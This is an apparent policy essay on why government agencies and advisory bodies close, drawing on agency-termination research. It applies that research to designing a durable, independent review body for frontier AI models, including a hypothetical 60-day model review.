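Political scientists used to treat government agencies as almost immortal. Herbert Kaufman tested this belief in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which examined 421 agencies inside US executive departments, comparing those of 1923 with those of 1973. Only 27 of the agencies that existed in 1923, or about 15 percent, had closed by 1973.

Lewis (2002) objected in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this method favored survivors. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 didn't exist in either of the two years Kaufman examined, so he never counted it. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, and those agencies may be less secure.

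Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal agencies, to list 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had closed. His article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent. He counted an agency as closed if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Some of the closures were therefore more like reorganizations. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

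He then estimated that an agency's risk of closing in any given year was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. If an agency had a 5 percent chance of closing each year under a president from the same party, it would have about an 8.4 percent chance under one from a different party. Over a four-year term, its risk would rise from about 19 to 29 percent. The yearly risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than tripled when control of the whole government had passed from one party to the other. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

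An agency's age also affects its risk of being closed. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, assume that closing an agency is difficult and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned how it behaves. They found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency opens. The American and British AI institutes will reach that age in late 2028.

*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied the British executive agencies that carried out work for government departments between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

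These studies don't show how likely a body like the ARC is to survive. Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies, although he included OTA, and he counted an agency as surviving as long as the directory listed it, even if it had lost its leaders and staff. His data end in 1997, too early to include a revival like that of ACUS in 2010.

### What a few cases can add

Lewis found that, among hundreds of agencies, those with a statute of their own lasted longer. In the table, all four bodies with their own statute closed and the four without one are still open, but Lewis's result is far more reliable on this point. Two of the four survivors are also only three years old, and the other two serve the parliaments that pay for them.

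The cases are also a biased sample, because OTA and the ARC are well known partly for having closed. A fair test of whether having few users leads to closure would need a list of advisory bodies with few users, including the obscure ones that nobody tried to close, and no such list seems to exist.

But the cases show how a closure happens, which a statistical model cannot. In Lewis's data, having a statute halves a body's risk of closure. It does not remove the risk, because a body can lose its funding while its statute stays in force, as happened to OTA, ACUS and the ARC. Congress also closed OTA and ACUS when a Democrat was president and Republicans controlled Congress, a combination that should be relatively safe according to Lewis's results. The cases are therefore most useful for finding weak points in a design, and the statistics for judging how much a remedy is likely to help.

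### A change of government

The usual protection against a new government is a statute, perhaps with fixed terms for the body's leaders and seats for more than one party. Political scientists call such features insulation. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated that a statute raised an agency's chance of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 percentage points. Agencies whose leaders had fixed terms had about a 35 percent chance of lasting that long, compared with 25 percent for the others, though the difference could be due to luck. Rules requiring party balance more than doubled the chance.

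Agencies run by boards or commissions were less durable than those run by a single administrator, unless they also had fixed terms and party balance. Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to what a middle-of-the-road member of Congress wants, but he had to assume this because nobody had measured policy across so many agencies.

In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has since taken away much of the value of fixed terms. Soon after returning to office, President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, who had seven-year terms and by law could be removed only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that the president may remove commissioners at will because the commission exercises executive power. The ruling also weakens party balance, since a president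 can now dismiss the other party's members.

The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who hold no executive power from being fired. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the head of a purely advisory AI review body, but it almost certainly could not protect the head of one that can block a model.

Other countries can still use fixed terms, but a government can let the terms expire and appoint no replacements, as Australia's did with the ARC. A clause that keeps members in office until their successors take over would prevent this, though it would sometimes keep people whom nobody would reappoint.

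A board under shared party control, where each party can block a subject, will avoid some of the questions that most need an answer. A statute that names the tests a reviewer must run can also go out of date. Officials may still be running those tests years after they no longer suit current models, so the statute should define the reviewer's duties and let the staff choose the tests.

### Too few users

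Legislators can create users for a review body by requiring departments to consult it. A law might require a department to ask the body about any automated program that affects more than 10,000 people, and to publish a reply to its advice. The department would then need the body, and so would the minister who wanted the program to start on time. But a duty to consult can quickly become a formality, as the duty to complete an impact assessment did for the Canadian department that answered six questions with the same paragraph.

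An assessment office could also gain users by accepting requests from people other than committee chairs. The Congressional Research Service lists changing who can start an assessment as one of Congress's options for a revived office. This would widen the office's support but also add to its work. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, and each answer took one analyst two weeks, the office would need about 23 analysts working 46 weeks a year for those questions alone. That is about a sixth of the permanent staff that OTA was allowed.

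In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Goldman recommends a less formal approach called boundary spanning. Boundary spanners are staff who follow both the research and the politics, work out what evidence a decision maker could use and when, and build the relationships through which researchers and decision makers exchange questions and findings. She helped write a 2018 paper that defined the practice, so she is not a neutral judge of it. Still, a water manager and a county agent did much the same job in the Nebraska aquifer project. But boundary spanning takes time away from research, and a critic can describe it as drumming up business, as Warner did with OTA.

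An adviser that answers only its users' questions will miss problems that nobody in power wants to examine. Bedford explains that the Kerr Committee wanted the ARC to choose its own subjects as well as take references from the attorney-general. An AI reviewer could do this too, by reserving a fifth of its budget for subjects it chooses.

### Slow answers

Deadlines can help prevent late advice, but the review period should start only when the reviewer has everything it needs. Otherwise a developer could shorten the review by handing over the model on time and the documents weeks later. Deadlines also favor questions that reviewers can answer quickly. A team can measure in a few days how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but it needs much longer to find out whether people come to rely too heavily on the model's medical advice. A reviewer with only short deadlines might stop studying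 these slower questions.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by reporting in stages, giving a first finding while the decision is still open and a fuller one later. Many readers mistook OTA's 1984 missile defense paper for the office's official judgment. To avoid similar confusion, reviewers should explain on the first page of an early report which tests are unfinished and who has checked the results.

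### An offended sponsor

A reviewer is in danger when its findings embarrass its funders, especially if they also decide what the public sees. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) calls CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in the same sentence that reports the request for its officials to answer informally to the White House. Calling a body independent gives it little protection if no rule specifies who may read, change or stop a report.

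A right to publish would provide that rule. The statute could require the reviewer to release a summary on a fixed date, whatever the minister thought of it. Australia has a version of this, which requires the attorney-general to put the ARC's inquiry reports before Parliament. To avoid helping attackers, the summary could name the model, the dates, the kind of access and the result of each group of tests, but keep the technical details secret.

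Publication has two drawbacks. In the study by James and colleagues, media attention made ministers more likely to close agencies they had inherited, so a reviewer that is often in the news may be closed sooner. Developers are also likely to be more careful about what they share. Under a voluntary system, a company that dislikes a published finding can withhold its next model from the reviewer, so a right to publish works much better alongside a legal right of access.

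Iris Liu proposes another way to protect awkward findings: splitting the work between a decision maker and a separate assessor. This takes time, because two organizations must secure and understand the same model. It also leaves the assessor worried about its next contract, so contracts should last longer than one budget year.

### A small budget line

Funding that does not depend on an annual vote seems to protect agencies. James and colleagues found that British agencies were somewhat safer when they relied less on the government's budget. The size of the budget may matter less than OTA's history suggests. Lewis found no clear difference in survival between agencies with larger and smaller starting budgets, or between those with and without their own line in the federal budget. He also notes that he and Carpenter found closures less likely when public finances were tight. Governments apparently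 do not close most agencies to save money, which fits the view that OTA was mainly a symbol. But Lewis's data did not include purely advisory bodies, which are usually the smallest.

Developers are the natural payers for a frontier AI reviewer. A fee for each test would be simple but would encourage companies to submit fewer models. A levy on every developer above a certain size avoids this, because a company pays the same whether or not it asks for a review. If six developers split an annual budget of $36 million equally, each would pay $6 million, which is little compared with the cost of building a leading model.

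The risk is that the companies funding the reviewer could capture it. With six payers, the reviewer would lose a sixth of its income if one of them moved abroad or fell below the threshold, and its managers would know this when they wrote a report on that company. Payers also tend to feel entitled to a say. Legislators could reduce the risk by fixing the formula in law, having the tax authority collect the money, and giving the companies no role in choosing tests or staff. A reserve worth a year's spending would also help.

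A levy also makes a reviewer less answerable to elected politicians. Lewis observes that self-financed agencies escape both Congress's yearly spending decisions and the president's control. And a levy protects a body only while the government lets it keep the money, which a statute does not guarantee. According to Bedford, Australia's information commissioner, like the ARC, had a legal mandate but lost much of the funding needed to carry it out.

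### Advice without force

A body with legal power over companies is harder to close than one that can only advise them. Lewis put a regulatory agency's chance of lasting 50 years at about 48 percent, compared with 25 percent for otherwise similar agencies. This is partly because companies may still need a regulator's decisions after it closes. Railroads and trucking companies did when the Interstate Commerce Commission closed, so Congress had to create a successor.

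Regulatory power creates risks for a review body. A company denied a license has a direct reason to attack the regulator, and the leading AI companies can afford to do so for years. Many people will assume that the government vouches for a product it has approved. If someone then used an approved model to attack a hospital, the reviewer would share the blame. Lewis lists large, visible failures among the reasons governments close agencies.

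Legislators can also give a reviewer powers between advice and a veto, such as the power to demand documents, require a public reply to its findings, or postpone a release once for a limited time. Australia's 2024 law similarly gives an agency three months to tell the ARC how it has dealt with a systemic problem. In the United States, the power to postpone a release would probably count as executive power, so the reviewer's director would lose any protection from dismissal. The power to require a reply might not have that effect.

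### A reviewer with 60 days

Suppose a country has created a reviewer with most of these features: a statute, a director with a fixed term, money from a levy and a duty to publish. It can only advise, except that it may delay a release once, by 30 days, if the model crosses a published danger threshold. A developer gives it a finished model 60 days before the planned release.

The reviewer spends the first five days checking that it has what it needs, including a version of the model without safeguards and the results of the developer's own tests. If something is missing, the 60 days do not start. By day 25 the reviewer has run its main tests for hacking, biological weapons and sabotage. This is realistic, judging by the pace of the American center's work on GLM-5.2.

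If the model fails all ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The reviewer would need 59 failures in a row to be equally confident that the rate was below 5 percent. Sixty days is enough for that many attempts, but each one uses expensive computing power, so the reviewer has to decide which dangers justify the cost.

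On day 25 the developer receives a private first report that the model can find serious flaws in hospital software and that users can easily get around its safeguards. The developer improves the safeguards and returns the model on day 40. The reviewer now has 20 days to test the changes and write its summary. If the developer changed the model again on day 55, the published report would describe a model nobody would ever use. The law therefore needs a date, perhaps day 45, after which any important change leads to a short extra review.

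The duty to reply also needs adjusting, because a health ministry with three months to answer, as Australian agencies have, would reply after the release. The ministry should instead receive the first report when the developer does and answer by day 50. By then it might have warned hospitals to install a repair. Sharing the report this early would increase the risk of leaks, because more people would know about an unrepaired flaw.

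On day 50 the trade minister, who is trying to persuade the developer to build a data center, asks the director to delay the report. The director can answer that the law sets the date. The minister cannot fire her or cut her budget that year, though he can support a bill to abolish the levy. These protections depend on one another. The legal deadline would do little if the minister could fire the director for meeting it, and a director with a secure job could still give in if the minister controlled her staff's salaries.

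By day 60 the tests for sabotage are inconclusive. A purely advisory reviewer would publish that result, and the developer would go ahead. A gatekeeper would have to approve or refuse the model without knowing whether it was safe. The imagined reviewer can use its extra 30 days and, if the question is still unsettled, report that it doesn't know and say what evidence would help. Some of that evidence may appear only once people use the model, so the reviewer should examine it again after six months on the market.

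If developers submitted 24 models a year, the reviewer would be examining four at once on average, and more when rivals released their models together. It would need at least four teams and some spare capacity. Without them, it would be under pressure to run shallower tests to meet the deadline, and an outsider might not notice.

In this imagined test, the publication date, the levy and the right to full access would matter most within 60 days. Party balance would hardly matter, because its benefits appear over several elections. The power to postpone a release would give the developer a stronger reason to address the first report, but it is also the power the developer's lobbyists would attack first.

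### How AI differs from the older cases

OTA could rely largely on published research, but an AI reviewer needs evidence that belongs to private companies, such as unreleased models and records of internal incidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by developers or evaluators they choose, since the American and British institutes also test models. The article proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would weaken developers' influence over evaluators, who would still need access to the models.

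AI also changes much faster than the technologies OTA assessed. OTA took a year and a half to assess missile defense, and the main facts about rockets and lasers changed little in that time. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model for only about a month in the summer of 2026 before Kimi K3 overtook it. No reviewer can examine every version in depth, but one could fully review only those models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors and give the rest a shorter check. Reviewers would also have to keep rebuilding their tests, which is a better argument for a permanent body than any that OTA's defenders had.

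Demand for AI review is stronger too, at least for now. No industry wanted OTA enough to fight for it in 1995. Now leading developers are asking for outside testing, and the bill to put CAISSI into law has support from both parties, as Roll Call reported. This support may be less dependable than it looks. A company may favor government testing because it reassures customers, or because it hopes one federal review will replace many state laws, but it might change its mind if a reviewer finds fault with its most important product.

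Public demand is harder to judge. Bills from both parties suggest that voters care, but interest can fade between incidents. Australia revived the ARC only after Robodebt had harmed hundreds of thousands of people. An effective AI reviewer might have few dramatic failures to cite when it requested its annual funding.

### The case against making a reviewer last

An elected government should be able to close a body that does poor or unnecessary work. Voters can remove a minister but not a reviewer, so a review body that no government can close or change may keep its founders' opinions for decades. The U.S. Supreme Court made a version of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The official summary of the ruling says that the president must be able to remove officials because "then, and only then, can they remain accountable" to him, and he to the people.

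Lewis himself saw durable agencies as a problem for presidents, and gave Harry Truman as an example. As a senator in the 1930s, Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways because, he said, "Transportation should be no political football." As president, he found transport policy incoherent and had little power to change it. He came to support a single transport department that would bring the separate agencies under his control.

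For an AI review body, staying open after it is no longer competent may be a greater danger than being closed. Its tests could fall behind the models while its approval still reassured the public. Developers that had learned to pass the old tests would have a strong reason to defend it. Closing such a body and starting again might make people safer.

James and colleagues found no link between British agencies missing their targets and being closed, and the replacements performed no better than the ones ministers had closed. This weakens the argument that making public bodies easy to close keeps them good, though targets are an imperfect measure of quality and these agencies were not review bodies.

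It is better to make a government explain a closure in public and take responsibility for what happens next than to try to make a reviewer permanent. The law could require an independent evaluation every seven years, followed by a vote on whether to keep the reviewer. Between these scheduled votes, the government would need a separate vote to close it or to cut its budget by more than half, and would have to name and fund whoever took over each duty. Seats left empty for six months would be filled automatically from a list drawn up by an outside panel. The scheduled vote would give opponents a date to organize around, so it should not fall in the fifth year, when the risk of closure seems to be highest. Of the four closures, Denmark's came closest to this standard.
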